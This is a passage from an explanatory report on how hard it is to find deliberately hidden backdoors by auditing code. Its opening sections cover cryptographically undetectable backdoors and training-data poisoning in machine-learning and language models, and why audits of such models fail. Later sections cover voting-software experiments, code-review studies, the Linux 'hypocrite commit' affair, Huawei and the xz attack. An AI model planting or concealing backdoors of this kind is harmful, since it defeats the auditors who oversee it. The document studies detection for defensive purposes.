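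Even a practical version would not automatically hide a backdoor. The guarantee covers two programs that always behave alike, but a program with a backdoor behaves differently from the same program without it when the trigger occurs. This is only partly reassuring, because cryptographers can build stronger tools from this one. It is more reassuring that the scrambled program would be huge and unreadable, so an auditor could refuse it on sight.

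### Undetectable backdoors in trained models

Auditors cannot screen neural networks by rejecting the ones that look unreadable, because all of them do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company adds a backdoor so that a tiny change to any application gets it approved, then sells applicants the change they need. The paper has two main results on whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

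One result applies to any model, but only if the bank is limited to submitting applications and seeing the decisions. If secure digital signatures exist, the bank could not in any realistic amount of time find a single application on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

The other result is more troubling for auditors. Even with all the weights and the training data, the bank has no efficient way to tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The proof covers two simple training methods, one of which produces networks with a single hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard and that the company controls the random numbers used in training.

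Turning such a network into a readable program would not get around the theorem. If translating the network and inspecting the code could efficiently expose the backdoor, the two steps together would be an efficient way to detect it, which the theorem rules out. The same applies to any other method of interpreting networks, including those not yet invented.

But the theorem applies to models that a malicious company has trained in a particular way. It doesn't show that an honestly trained network is likely to contain such a backdoor, or that every backdoor is undetectable. The two training methods are also far simpler than those used for today's language models. The bank could also supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company had used them correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such proofs would add a lot of work, and that the harder case is a client who also depends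 on the company's expertise.

An attacker who can only tamper with the training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a backdoor through the labels on training examples, the method used in most studies of backdoors in language models. The training has to teach the model which inputs are triggers, so a defender with an equally large set of correctly labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the attacker's model is wrong about at most 5% of triggers and 5% of ordinary inputs, the defender's copy will be wrong about at most 5% of all inputs. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but was impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

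That result does not cover attackers who set the weights directly. It also assumes that the defender has a collection of triggers to learn from, and an auditor with such a collection would already know that the model had a backdoor.

Another approach is to make a backdoor useless without finding it. One method in the 2022 paper adds random noise to each input to try to disrupt the tiny change that triggers the backdoor. It works only if the defender knows roughly how large that change is, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it.

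Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that in some cases a defender can remove or weaken even an undetectable backdoor. They build on the idea that the correct output for one input can sometimes be worked out from the outputs for other, randomly chosen inputs. Suppose the correct outputs follow a rule f for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). To estimate f(x), the defender picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. The defender never runs the model on x itself, which may be a trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time for every x, including triggers.

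The defender can do this without reading the model's weights or code, but the correct answers must have a suitable mathematical structure that the defender knows. That is plausible for some scientific calculations, but much less so for deciding on a loan or answering a question in English.

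## Bugs planted in voting software

The contests don't show how often readers miss harmful code. Two experiments with voting software provide better evidence. In both, some people planted harmful changes in a small, clean program, and the experimenters recorded which changes other people found by reading the code.

After the disputed US presidential election of 2000, many election officials turned to voting machines that kept no paper ballots. Anyone who rigs the program on such a machine can change the result, and officials have nothing to recount.

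### The Hack-a-Vote course

Dan Wallach and students at Rice University wrote Hack-a-Vote, an imitation voting machine of about 2,000 lines of Java, to show how easily a developer could rig a real one. Their first version contained about 150 lines of cheating code, all in one file. They removed those lines and gave the program to a graduate computer security class, whose students worked in pairs.

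Each pair of students first had two weeks to play developers bribed to rig an election without getting caught. Each pair then had one week to audit two other pairs' versions for serious security flaws. Wallach's team forbade the auditors to compare a version with the original, because a standard tool would have listed the changed lines at once, and a real auditor may have no honest original. The students had to rely on their memory of the original.

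Some pairs altered the votes directly and tried to hide this from testers. One version altered votes only on terminals numbered above two, because the pair expected testers to set up two at most. Another did so only after the machine had taken a certain number of votes. Other pairs let people vote more than once, stored the votes in an order that revealed who had cast them, or gave someone a way to shut a machine down. The subtlest change affected how the program decided whether two candidates were the same person. If one candidate's name was the beginning of another's, one of them received both sets of votes and the other disappeared from the count.

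Two pairs audited each version. At least one of the two found every change except one, and both found about two changes in three. These figures are enough to estimate how well a single pair did, because the detection rates of two auditors always add up to the share that both found plus the share that at least one found. If "every change except one" means about 95%, the average pair found

(0.67 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.81,

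or roughly four changes in five. A single pair would have missed the fifth, in a short program that they already knew.

The second pair helped about as much as an independent auditor would. Two independent auditors who each find 81% of the changes would together find 96% (1 − 0.19²), close to the actual result. The students therefore showed no sign of the shared blind spots that make extra reviewers less useful, though a class of about a dozen is too small to rule them out.

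The change that all four of its auditors missed was an option for starting a voting terminal in a way that disrupted its connection to the officials' console and put the machine out of action. Auditors noticed a few other changes but misjudged what they did. For instance, they saw that something was wrong with the comparison of candidates but did not work out that the fault would erase one candidate from the count. A mistake in the students' sabotage may have made that change harder to analyse. Such cases were counted as found in the experiment. In a real audit, findings like these might do little good, because a reviewer who reports an odd comparison as a minor fault gives officials no reason to suspect the developer.

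Wallach's team listed several advantages that the students had over real auditors. They knew the honest program and could compare other versions with it from memory. The program was only 2,000 lines long, with clean code and good comments. The rules also forbade drastic changes, such as rewriting a major part of the system. But the students were not full-time auditors and had only a week for two programs.

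One system made by Diebold, a large manufacturer of voting machines, had more than 50,000 lines of code. An employee of the company that independently reviewed the code thought it would be easy to hide something malicious in it, and put the chance that it would go unnoticed at 99.9%. That figure is an opinion, since nobody had planted anything in the code to test it.

### Auditing without knowing which programs are rigged

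Every Hack-a-Vote version was rigged, and the auditors knew it, so the experiment can't show how often they would have judged a clean program to be rigged. Avi Rubin, a computer scientist who also studied the Diebold code, ran a course in 2004 that was closer to a real audit in this respect. The blog post *hiding bad code is easy finding it is hard* (2006) quotes his description of the course from the book *Brave New Ballot*.

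Rubin's students worked in small groups, each of which wrote a voting machine from scratch. Each group also made a second version with a backdoor that let a voter change the totals and the machine's log without leaving a trace. In the last third of the course, each group examined three machines from other groups. One had no backdoor, one had a backdoor, and Rubin chose the third at random. The students had to work out which machines had backdoors by reading the code and running the machines.

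Many groups hid their backdoors successfully. Others were caught, but in one case the auditors found the cheating almost by accident, because the group that wrote the code had used a compiler incompatible with the auditors' compiler. Rubin concluded that hiding malicious code is much easier than finding it.

This result is less encouraging than Hack-a-Vote's, which may be due to differences between the courses. Rubin's auditors had never seen an honest version of the program, so they couldn't rely on memory to spot changes. Their opponents had also designed the whole program and could arrange it around the backdoor. An auditor of a real system is usually in the same position. But Rubin's account omits how many backdoors the students found and how many honest machines they accused, so we can't calculate a detection rate or a false alarm rate here either.

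*Course investigates vote tampering* (Youngblood, 2008) reports that Wallach, who was still setting the Hack-a-Vote project that year, had noticed that auditors were more likely to find added code than to notice deletions. This makes sense, since an added line may look out of place, while noticing a deletion requires knowing what the program should contain. One Hack-a-Vote pair omitted the step that shuffles the votes before storing them, so there was no suspicious line to find. The pony in Bau's rewritten NetHack also involves an omission, in that case a missing check on the zombie's health.

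### Pvote, a program written for its reviewers

Ka-Ping Yee, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to make the auditor's job easier by writing Pvote, a voting program that reviewers could understand completely. In *Extending prerendered-interface voting software to support accessibility and other ballot features*, Yee argues that publishing a program's code does not make the program trustworthy, because somebody also has to review the code, and most voting software is too large and complex for that. Yee counted over 31,000 lines of code in one Diebold machine, excluding comments and blank lines, compared with 460 in Pvote.

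Pvote is short because most of the voting interface is in a separate file, the ballot definition. Before the election, designers prepare all the images and sounds for this file and specify what should happen after each touch or key press. Pvote only presents this material, responds to the voter as the file specifies and records the choices. Anyone can test the ballot definition on an ordinary computer, and designers can change it without a new review of the program.

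When two designs both did the job, Yee chose the one that made the program simpler. For example, Pvote stores its images uncompressed, which takes far more space but avoids the code needed to decompress them. Yee's reason was that "security reviews are expensive, but storage is cheap."

People still have to check the ballot definition, so Yee designed it to save them work too. A blind voter hears each candidate's name in several messages, such as one that confirms a choice and one that reviews it later. If designers recorded every message separately, a reviewer would have to listen to all of them to check that none named the wrong candidate. Pvote lets designers record each name once and combine it with the rest of the message. With 50 candidates and 4 kinds of message, the reviewer listens to 54 clips (50 names and 4 messages) instead of 200, and a machine can check that the ballot definition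 combines them consistently.

The 460 lines need a Python interpreter, a much larger general-purpose program that carries out their instructions. When Yee presented Pvote at a workshop in August 2007, most of the discussion was about whether to trust the interpreter, according to *2007 USENIX/ACCURATE Electronic Voting Technology Workshop* (Derr, 2007). Yee thought it deserved more trust than voting software because it was written earlier and for other purposes, but acknowledged that the question was open. The cryptographer Ron Rivest suggested that Java might be safer because researchers had more closely studied the software that runs Java programs.

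Another talk at the workshop showed that this mattered in practice. Ariel Feldman and colleagues at Princeton University had written a program that stole votes on a Diebold machine. It ran alongside the voting program and altered the stored votes without changing Diebold's source code, so even a perfect audit of that code would not have found it.

### Three bugs in 100 lines

In 2007 a small group of security experts reviewed the voting program Pvote, as Yee describes in a doctoral dissertation from that year. After the experts had examined the original program, Yee and David Wagner, one of Yee's advisers, planted three bugs in it, which they rated easy, medium and hard. The reviewers knew which 100 lines contained the bugs, but none of them found the hard one.

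The reviewers had a lot of help. In *RSA is dead*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Wagner (2013) recalls that they received an explanation of Pvote's design and a document arguing in detail that the original program was secure. Yee and Wagner were also available to answer questions. They wanted to imitate an attack by a dishonest developer, so they warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. To save time, though, they promised to tell the truth about anything the reviewers could have checked themselves, such as how a feature of Python works.

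The reviewers knew only that the 100 lines contained at least one bug, so a reviewer who had found one couldn't tell whether to keep looking.

Yee's dissertation gives inconsistent figures for the length of the review. The review chapter gives a total of about 20 reviewer-hours, while Appendix E gives about 20 on one day and 13 on another. By either count, the reviewers spent far more time on each line than the students at Rice. Even if every student had put 20 hours into the audit, a pair would have had 40 hours for two 2,000-line programs, or 36 seconds a line. In Yee's review, 20 hours on 100 lines is 12 minutes a line.

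The Pvote reviewers had more time and expertise than the Hack-a-Vote reviewers but still missed a bug, most likely because the people who planted the bugs were also more skilled. Yee had written the program and Wagner was an expert in computer security, whereas the students at Rice were new to the Hack-a-Vote code and had two weeks to sabotage it. If so, Hack-a-Vote's detection rate of about 80% is better evidence of how well auditors catch bugs planted by students than of how well they would do against a serious attacker.

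The hard bug could crash the program but did not steal votes. The one change that no Hack-a-Vote auditor found also disabled machines without altering a vote. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but auditors who think of election fraud as changing votes may pay less attention to faults that only stop a machine. Such a fault can also decide an election if it stops machines in neighbourhoods that mostly support one party.

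### Fatigue, trust and confidence

Reviewers told Yee that they got tired, unsurprisingly at 12 minutes a line. Fatigue matters for any plan that depends on people reading code closely for months. It also means that the last of the 20 reviewer-hours was probably less effective than the first.

The reviewers also found it hard to stay suspicious of a friendly author, even though Yee and Wagner had told them to expect lies. In an ordinary review, the author is a colleague whom the reviewer often likes and has to keep working with, and nobody has warned the reviewer about deception. An attacker may gain more from being pleasant and helpful than from disguising the code further.

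Reviewers also raised the problem of misleading annotations. A note explaining what a passage does saves time if it is true, but a reader who accepts it may stop checking the code itself. The organiser of the JavaScript contest had admitted to the same weakness when reading well-commented code. Comments helped make Hack-a-Vote easy to inspect, so an auditor who distrusts the author must choose between ignoring them, which makes reading slower, and using them, which gives the author some influence over the auditor's judgement.

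In a survey, the reviewers were fairly confident that Pvote had no accidental bugs, but most were not confident that it had no malicious ones. Its author had kept the program as small and clear as possible, and few real systems will be easier to read. The answers are opinions, but the missed bug suggests that the reviewers judged their own limits well. For readable AI, the answers suggest that clear code is more useful for finding honest mistakes than for ruling out sabotage.

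### The cost of reading every line

Yee used the rate of 12 minutes a line to estimate what it would cost to review a large program with the same care. For 100,000 lines, the sum is

100,000 × 12 minutes = 1,200,000 minutes = 20,000 hours,

which is ten person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. On the figures in Appendix E, the answer could be anywhere between 6.5 and 16.5 person-years, depending on which of the hours one counts.

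At Yee's rate, one person would take 13 years to review the 130,000 lines of the program NetHack. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would spend 18 seconds on each line. Yee's rate is much slower, but it is still too fast for a thorough audit, because experts working at that rate missed a bug even when they knew which 100 lines to search.

The calculation also assumes that a program ten times as long takes ten times as long to review. In another message to the cryptography list, *how reliably do audits spot backdoors?*, Frantz (2013) argues that the work grows faster than that, because an attacker can spread a backdoor over several places in the code that each look innocent. If a flaw depends on two lines, a region of 100 lines contains 4,950 pairs that could hold it, while Diebold's 31,000 lines contain about 480 million. The work grows more slowly than these numbers, because most pairs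 are unrelated and no reviewer checks them all. But flaws of this kind do exist, as in Åkesson's warhead program, where the flaw came from two definitions in separate files.

### Objections and attempts to repeat the test

Frantz was replying to Bill Cox, who doubted that the Pvote result meant much. Cox thought that bugs confined to 100 lines "would not have survived a year of open source review", and that the result would have been different if Cox had planted the bugs and Wagner had looked for them. Frantz, who knew some of the reviewers, said they were very good at finding obscure bugs and called the small number they found "quite scary". The experimenters had limited the search to 100 lines only because the reviewers had little time.

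Cox has a point about time, because outsiders who can read a program for months do find problems. *Security analysis of the Australian Capital Territory's eVACS 2020/2024* (2024) describes problems in the territory's electronic voting system. In 2020 a strict confidentiality agreement prevented the researchers from doing a similar analysis. After the territory published the code early in 2024, they found a bias in how the software made a supposedly random choice, and a threat to the secrecy of the vote, in time to report both before that year's election. The bias was easy to correct, but the privacy problem had no straightforward fix.

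Elliot Proebstel, who had studied one voting machine without its source code and later worked with access to source code, told the 2007 workshop that having the code made the work much easier. So there is good evidence that readable code helps auditors. But nobody is known to have hidden the Australian flaws on purpose, and publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will look in the right place. People were still finding security holes in Sendmail, a popular email program, in 2003, when its code had been public for nearly 20 years.

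Three days after Frantz's message, Wagner posted a reconstruction of the sabotaged version of Pvote with the 100 lines marked, and invited Cox and everyone else to look for the bugs and send in their answers privately. Unlike the 2007 reviewers, participants couldn't question the authors and received only part of the document on Pvote's security, but they could take as long as they liked. They could also have cheated by looking up the original program. Wagner described the exercise as entertainment and education, not as a controlled experiment. No results appear to have been published, and no one seems to have repeated the original review under controlled conditions.

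The Pvote experiment was a single trial with few reviewers, little time and a language that some of them did not know well. One hard bug is not enough to estimate how often reviewers find hard bugs, because even a group that normally finds 80% of them has a 20% chance of missing any given one. The experiment does show that experts can miss a planted bug in 100 lines of clear code, even when they know it is there.

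The test may have been fairly easy for the reviewers. Wagner stresses that Pvote was "designed to be secure" and that the bugs were an afterthought. A dishonest author could have designed the whole program to make room for a backdoor, as Rubin's students were free to do.

### Smaller programs, simpler languages and tests

Yee's first remedy was to keep programs small, not to give up on reviewing code. At 12 minutes a line, one person could review all 460 lines of Pvote in 92 hours, while the Diebold program would take 6,200 hours. For the cost of reviewing the Diebold program once, election officials could have 67 people review Pvote separately. This is a large advantage if reviewers overlook different things, as the Hack-a-Vote pairs seem to have done, but a smaller one against a bug that nearly everyone overlooks.

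Yee could shorten Pvote by moving work into the ballot definition and leaving out features such as image compression. Someone who turns a trained neural network into code may not have these options, because the code has to reproduce what the model computes, however many lines that takes.

Yee also recommended restricted languages, which leave out features that make code hard to review. Reviewers then have fewer rules to know, which would particularly help those new to the language. Several Hack-a-Vote pairs relied on Java's more complicated features. Some hid their changes in error-handling code, because an error can make a program jump past a security check. One pair gave a variable the same name as an existing part of the program, so that a familiar-looking instruction ran the pair's own code. A simpler language could forbid such jumps and duplicate names, and an automatic tool could enforce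 the ban before anyone read the code. Wheeler's proposed countermeasures for underhanded code work in a similar way.

Other students needed no unusual language features. One group used a number already in the program for another purpose as a secret PIN, and a programmer could leave out the shuffle just as easily in any language. A restricted language can also make a program longer, because programmers must write out what a more powerful feature would do in one line. Neither experiment compared the same program in a full and a restricted language, so it is unclear how much restricting the language would improve detection.

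Yee's remaining advice was to combine review with testing and static analysis, the automatic checking of code without running it. Hack-a-Vote shows why these might work well together. A change that takes effect only on terminals numbered above two will pass most tests, but a reader may well ask why a voting program checks the terminal's number. The comparison that merged two candidates was hard for readers to understand, but a test with two suitable names would have exposed it, if someone had thought to try them. Tests are also a good way to catch deletions, because a tester can check whether votes come out shuffled without having to notice which line is missing.

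An attacker can prepare for testing. Wagner recalls that those who planted the bug deliberately chose one that would survive the routine pre-election test, in which officials cast at least one vote for each candidate and check the totals. Static analysis can catch some faults that this test never triggers, including certain kinds of crash, but no one measured how many of the planted bugs in either experiment it would have found.

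### Making the result independent of the program

Wallach's team concluded that too much is at stake in an election to rely on audits, automatic analysis and careful engineering alone. They wanted voting machines to print each vote on paper so voters could check it and officials could count the slips by hand. A rigged program might still falsify votes, but it would leave evidence.

Rivest later named this idea software independence. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) explains that a voting system is software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the result. Officials can meet this condition with a paper record that voters have checked, or with cryptography that lets the system publish a mathematical proof that it counted the votes correctly.

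The cryptographic version brings back some of the original difficulty, because someone has to make sure the proofs are sound. Swiss law required the authorities to open the code of an online voting system to public comment, and researchers who examined it found three ways a compromised computer could alter votes while appearing to prove that it had not. One of these produced a false proof that was indistinguishable from a true one.

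A paper record avoids this problem because voters know how they meant to vote and can see whether the slip is right. Many tasks that people might give an AI system have no such record of the correct answer. For those tasks, auditors of a model turned into code would have to rely on reading and testing the program more than Wallach's team thought safe for an election.

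## Human code review in experiments and in practice

Only a few students and experts took part in the experiments with voting software. To see how other programmers do, a team including David Wagner, who had helped plant the bugs in Pvote, hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) of three well-known types. The team reported in 2013 that none of the developers found all seven.

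Developers who had been programming for longer were not necessarily more accurate, so hiring them may not fix weak reviews. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, perhaps because some of them were readier to report anything that looked odd. If so, choosing the reviewers with the highest detection rates would also produce more false alarms.

### Familiar and unfamiliar flaws

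In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues ran a larger experiment online. Most of their 146 participants were working software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed about 140 lines of new Java code for managing employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security at this stage because they wanted people to review the code as they normally would.

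Eighty participants received a version of the program that pasted text typed by users straight into a database command, which lets an attacker add instructions to the command. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example. The other 66 received a version that did not check how many days of holiday an employee asked to buy, so an employee could enter a negative number and receive money instead of paying it.

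The reviewers found the SQL injection 65% of the time (52 of 80) and the flaw involving a negative number only 21% of the time (14 of 66). Both flaws come from an unchecked input and have much the same remedy. The two groups found an ordinary bug, which the researchers had added as a control, at similar rates (49% and 56%), so a difference in effort probably doesn't explain the gap. Braz and colleagues think the SQL injection was easier to find because reviewers already knew what an attack on it looks like, whereas they had to think of an attack on the other flaw themselves.

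This is a problem for anyone auditing code by a malicious author, who can choose a flaw that isn't in the textbooks. It may also be a problem for auditors of a model turned into code, because nobody has yet catalogued the harmful things such programs do.

Extra reviewers would help less with the unfamiliar flaw. Five independent reviewers would almost certainly find the SQL injection, but they would find the negative-number flaw only about 70% of the time. Real reviewers would probably do worse because they may share a blind spot.

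After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and invited the 80 who had missed it to look again. Twenty of them then found it, which raised the share of all participants who had found their flaw from 45% to 59%. The second review was optional, so some of the other 60 may not have looked very hard. Still, they had only about 140 lines to search, and the researchers had made sure that those lines were enough to reveal the flaw and how to exploit it.

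In a later experiment with 150 participants, Braz and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security raised their odds of finding a vulnerability about eightfold. A security checklist made no significant further difference, even when it was tailored to the flaw. Reviewers in everyday practice therefore seem to miss many security flaws because they aren't looking for them. An auditor who is already looking for them has less to gain from such a reminder.

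In the first experiment, frequent practice at reviewing code helped participants find the vulnerability, and whether they thought about security while programming also made a difference. But developers report that most companies expect them to check security during reviews without training them to do it. They also find it hard to see how separate parts of a program interact, and the flaw in Åkesson's warhead program came from such an interaction.

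Studies of real projects disagree about how much code review helps security. A study by Thompson and Wagner of more than 3,000 open-source projects, cited by Braz and colleagues, concluded that code review reduces security bugs. Research on Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, contradicts earlier findings that more reviews and more reviewers make software more secure. Another study found that only about 1% of review comments on Chromium concerned possible security flaws. That figure does not show how many flaws the reviewers missed, since most changes may not have had any.

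None of these studies tested whether reviewers could find flaws that someone had tried to hide. In the two online experiments, researchers planted flaws without disguising them, and the flaws in the 2013 application were of well-known types. The results are therefore most useful for estimating how well ordinary review catches honest mistakes.

### The Minnesota patches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux kernel maintainers would accept a small fix that also introduced a vulnerability. They emailed patches (proposed code changes) under false names, without warning the maintainers about the experiment. Anyone can email a patch, and the maintainer in charge of that part of the kernel decides whether to accept it.

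Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu wrote a paper about the experiment, which a leading security conference accepted. After the paper's summary drew criticism on Twitter, they responded with *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (Wu and Lu, 2020). They described sending three flawed patches of fewer than five lines each. Whenever a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they immediately pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to use the patch and supplied a correct one. By their account, maintainers agreed to this in all three cases, and none of the flawed patches entered any version of Linux.

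The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of ten kernel developers, published a different account in May 2021. Lu (2021) reproduced the board's report in a reply on the kernel's mailing list and, on behalf of the university's computer science department, confirmed its findings with one small addition. The board traced five patches to the two false names:

| Sent (August 2020) | Sender's name | Quality | What happened |
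|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | James Bond | Incomplete, but apparently an honest fix | Maintainer ignored it because of the false name |
| 9th | James Bond | Flawed | Maintainers rejected it within hours |
| 20th | George Acosta | Correct | Maintainer accepted it on the 28th |
| 20th | George Acosta | Flawed | Reviewer noticed and suggested corrections |
| 21st | James Bond | Flawed | Maintainer noticed and suggested corrections |

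The researchers say the patch of 4 August was a genuine fix, sent outside the experiment under the false name they had already set up on their computer. That leaves four patches in the experiment. Reviewers caught all three that were flawed. The university accepted this count.

Wu and Lu's account implies that maintainers first approved the flawed patches, but the surviving emails don't support this.

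In the thread begun on 9 August under the name "James Bond" (Bond, 2020), the maintainer Jiri Slaby rejected the patch about seven hours after it arrived. The patch reminded him of a change that developers had reverted in 2019. Another maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who had given a talk about that earlier change, remarked on the sender's name. The reviewers did well, but they had an advantage because much the same mistake had got into the kernel once before.

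The accepted patch added a single line that prints an error message. In the thread archived as Acosta (2020), the maintainer Herbert Xu applied it after a week. The sender asked the next day whether two instructions were in the right order, and Xu replied that it didn't matter. The thread contains no warning about a flaw and no request to withdraw the patch. The patch stayed in the kernel's code until Kroah-Hartman (2021) proposed removing it eight months later because the sender had used a false name. Kroah-Hartman explained that the patch was correct, and that its author had thought it harmful only because they misunderstood how that type of driver works. So Wu and Lu were right that no flawed patch entered Linux, but in this case only because of that misunderstanding.

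The board concluded that the review process had worked as intended. Its members included maintainers whose process was in question, but the emails for these two patches support its account, and the university had little reason to accept a false account that reflected badly on it.

Catching all three flawed patches is a good result, but three is a very small sample. A process that catches half of all flawed patches would catch three in a row one time in eight. The false name had also drawn attention, and the researchers did not know all of the code well. A patient attacker with a believable name and more knowledge of the kernel would be harder to catch.

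### Judging the author's intent

The reviewers noticed that the patches were wrong but not that the errors were deliberate. One reviewer assumed the sender was a beginner and explained how to correct the patch.

In April 2021 some kernel developers made the opposite error, mistaking poor patches for malicious ones. A member of the Minnesota group had sent several patches, and two developers questioned one of them. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) reports that Kroah-Hartman did not take it for an honest mistake and planned to undo many of the university's earlier changes. Kroah-Hartman also asked other maintainers to stop accepting patches from the university. But according to the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the new patches came from a separate project to find and fix bugs. The university later described them as well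 meant but of poor quality. When another developer objected that the kernel community had wrongly spoken of "bad faith", the board member Kees Cook agreed that the wording was "sub-optimal" (Cook, 2021).

In both 2020 and 2021, maintainers judged the code fairly well and misjudged only whether its author had meant to introduce the flaws. They took the deliberate flaws of 2020 for honest mistakes, then treated an honest mistake in 2021 as deliberate.

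Wu and Lu withdrew their paper on 26 April 2021. They gave two ethical reasons in their withdrawal letter (Wu and Lu, 2021). They had studied the kernel's developers and wasted their time without permission, and they did not want other researchers to copy the method. They did not address in the letter whether the paper described the patches accurately.

### Checking the university's earlier patches

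The most useful evidence from the affair concerns patches that nobody meant to be harmful. Kernel developers rechecked all of the hundreds of fixes that the university's researchers had contributed to Linux since 2018. According to a comment below LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), the board thanked 85 developers for this work.

They reviewed 435 accepted changes and found 349 of them correct. They listed 39 as needing correction, apparently including the harmless patch sent under a false name, and developers had already corrected another 25. Another faulty change was removed at its author's request. The remaining 21 no longer mattered or dated from before the research group existed. So about one in seven of the accepted changes had been faulty, although a maintainer had approved each of the 435.

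By the time the emergency review began, developers had corrected 25 of the faulty changes in the normal course of their work, and about 38 remained. So ordinary work on the kernel had caught about 40% of the known faults after they were accepted. The true share is lower if the emergency review also missed some, although developers might have found more in time. The detection rate for the original reviews can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody counted the faulty patches that maintainers had rejected.

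Many of these faults were probably minor, and a faulty change is not always useful to an attacker. But the maintainers accepted dozens of faulty changes from honest contributors, so an attacker who sends many useful patches could expect to get some flawed ones accepted too.

The second review also shows how much work follows when reviewers stop trusting an author. Once the developers doubted the university's intentions, they had to recheck years of its changes, most of which turned out to be fine. The board called reviewers' and maintainers' time the scarcest resource in the kernel community. It recommended, among other things, that experienced people at the university review patches before sending them, which would save some of that time but would not stop a dishonest insider.

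### Huawei's source code

Kernel maintainers usually review a few lines at a time. In Britain, a team of full-time auditors spent years reviewing the products of one company that the government did not fully trust.

The Chinese manufacturer Huawei supplied equipment for many of Britain's telephone and broadband networks. In 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Oxfordshire under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff had British security clearances and could examine the company's source code. From 2014 an oversight board, chaired by a senior British cyber-security official, reported on whether the centre's work kept the risk to national security under control.

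In its early reports, the board was satisfied that it did. But in 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance, and a year later it found that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems it had raised.

The auditors could not be sure that the source code they were reading had produced the software on Huawei's network equipment. That software was compiled, so the centre needed to compile the source code itself and check that the result matched what Huawei had installed. Huawei's build process was too disorderly to allow this reliably. A similar problem arises for a model turned into code if the original neural network stays in use, because auditors would need to know that the readable program behaves as the neural network does.

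The code was also in poor condition. The board's 2019 report described one product that contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. Keeping so many copies up to date is difficult, and an old copy may have flaws that OpenSSL's developers have since fixed. Over the years the centre reported hundreds of vulnerabilities and other problems to British network operators.

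British officials blamed these defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. That judgement covered only the defects the centre had found, so it could not rule out a backdoor the centre had missed. A backdoor is also easier to hide in code with hundreds of mistakes, and an attacker might be able to exploit an existing mistake without planting anything.

The centre's work shows that auditors with long access to source code can find many real problems. It doesn't give a detection rate for backdoors, because nobody outside Huawei knows whether there was one to find. In July 2020 the government banned purchases of new Huawei equipment for 5G networks from the end of that year, and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The auditors had not announced finding a backdoor. The government acted mainly because American sanctions would force Huawei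 to change its supply of chips, which officials thought would make future products too hard to assess.

### The Hot Lotto fraud

The Hot Lotto case certainly involved a backdoor. Eddie Tipton was in charge of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran draws for several American states, and he wrote software that picked the winning numbers. He altered it to make the numbers predictable on three dates a year, if the draw also fell on certain weekdays and late enough in the day. Tests on any other day would have shown nothing wrong, as with the vote-counting programs that miscounted only on Election Day.

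In December 2010 Tipton bought a ticket that won a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot. The lottery refused to pay because the claimants would not reveal who had bought the ticket. Investigators later published security-camera footage of the purchase, and people who knew Tipton recognised him. Investigators found the altered code only after his arrest in 2015, on an old machine that Wisconsin had used for a draw in 2007 and had kept. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017. Investigators found the backdoor because they were suspicious about a ticket, and nobody is known to have found it earlier by reading the program.

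The Tipton fraud should not count as a missed backdoor in any estimate of how well auditors read code, because the outside laboratory that certified the machines may never have seen the altered code. Prosecutors said in 2016 that the code was put on the machine after the laboratory's audit. That was one side's account, given before Tipton pleaded guilty, so it does not firmly establish what the laboratory saw. The case would be strong evidence against code review if the laboratory had read the altered code and approved it.

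If the prosecutors were right, the weakness was that an insider could still change the program between the audit and the draw. Officials could have guarded against this by comparing the software on each machine with the certified copy before every draw. The person making the comparison would not need to understand the code, but could not be the person who wrote it.

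## The xz backdoor and other attacks through open-source packages

Tipton could rig lottery draws because he was in charge of the software. An outsider can gain similar control by joining an open-source project, whose code anyone may read and offer to improve. Programmers build most software partly from packages, which are ready-made code that other people maintain, often without pay. They download JavaScript packages from the npm registry and Python packages from the PyPI registry. Packages depend on other packages, so a harmful change to a small package can reach thousands of programs whose developers have never heard of that package. An attack that reaches victims through code they install from someone they trust is called a supply-chain attack.

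### How an attacker took charge of xz

xz Utils is a set of tools for compressing files. Debian, Fedora and most other Linux distributions (ready-to-install versions of the operating system) include it. Lasse Collin designed its file format with others between 2005 and 2008, and maintained the program as an unpaid hobby. In February 2024 Collin's co-maintainer put a backdoor into it.

In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, the programmer Russ Cox (2024) traced the attack to 29 October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch. Other useful patches followed. From April 2022 two other people, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the project. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had got in the way, and that Jia Tan might soon have a bigger role. The complainers'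 email addresses don't seem to have appeared elsewhere on the internet, even in data breaches, so Cox thinks both people were probably fake identities created to pressure Collin.

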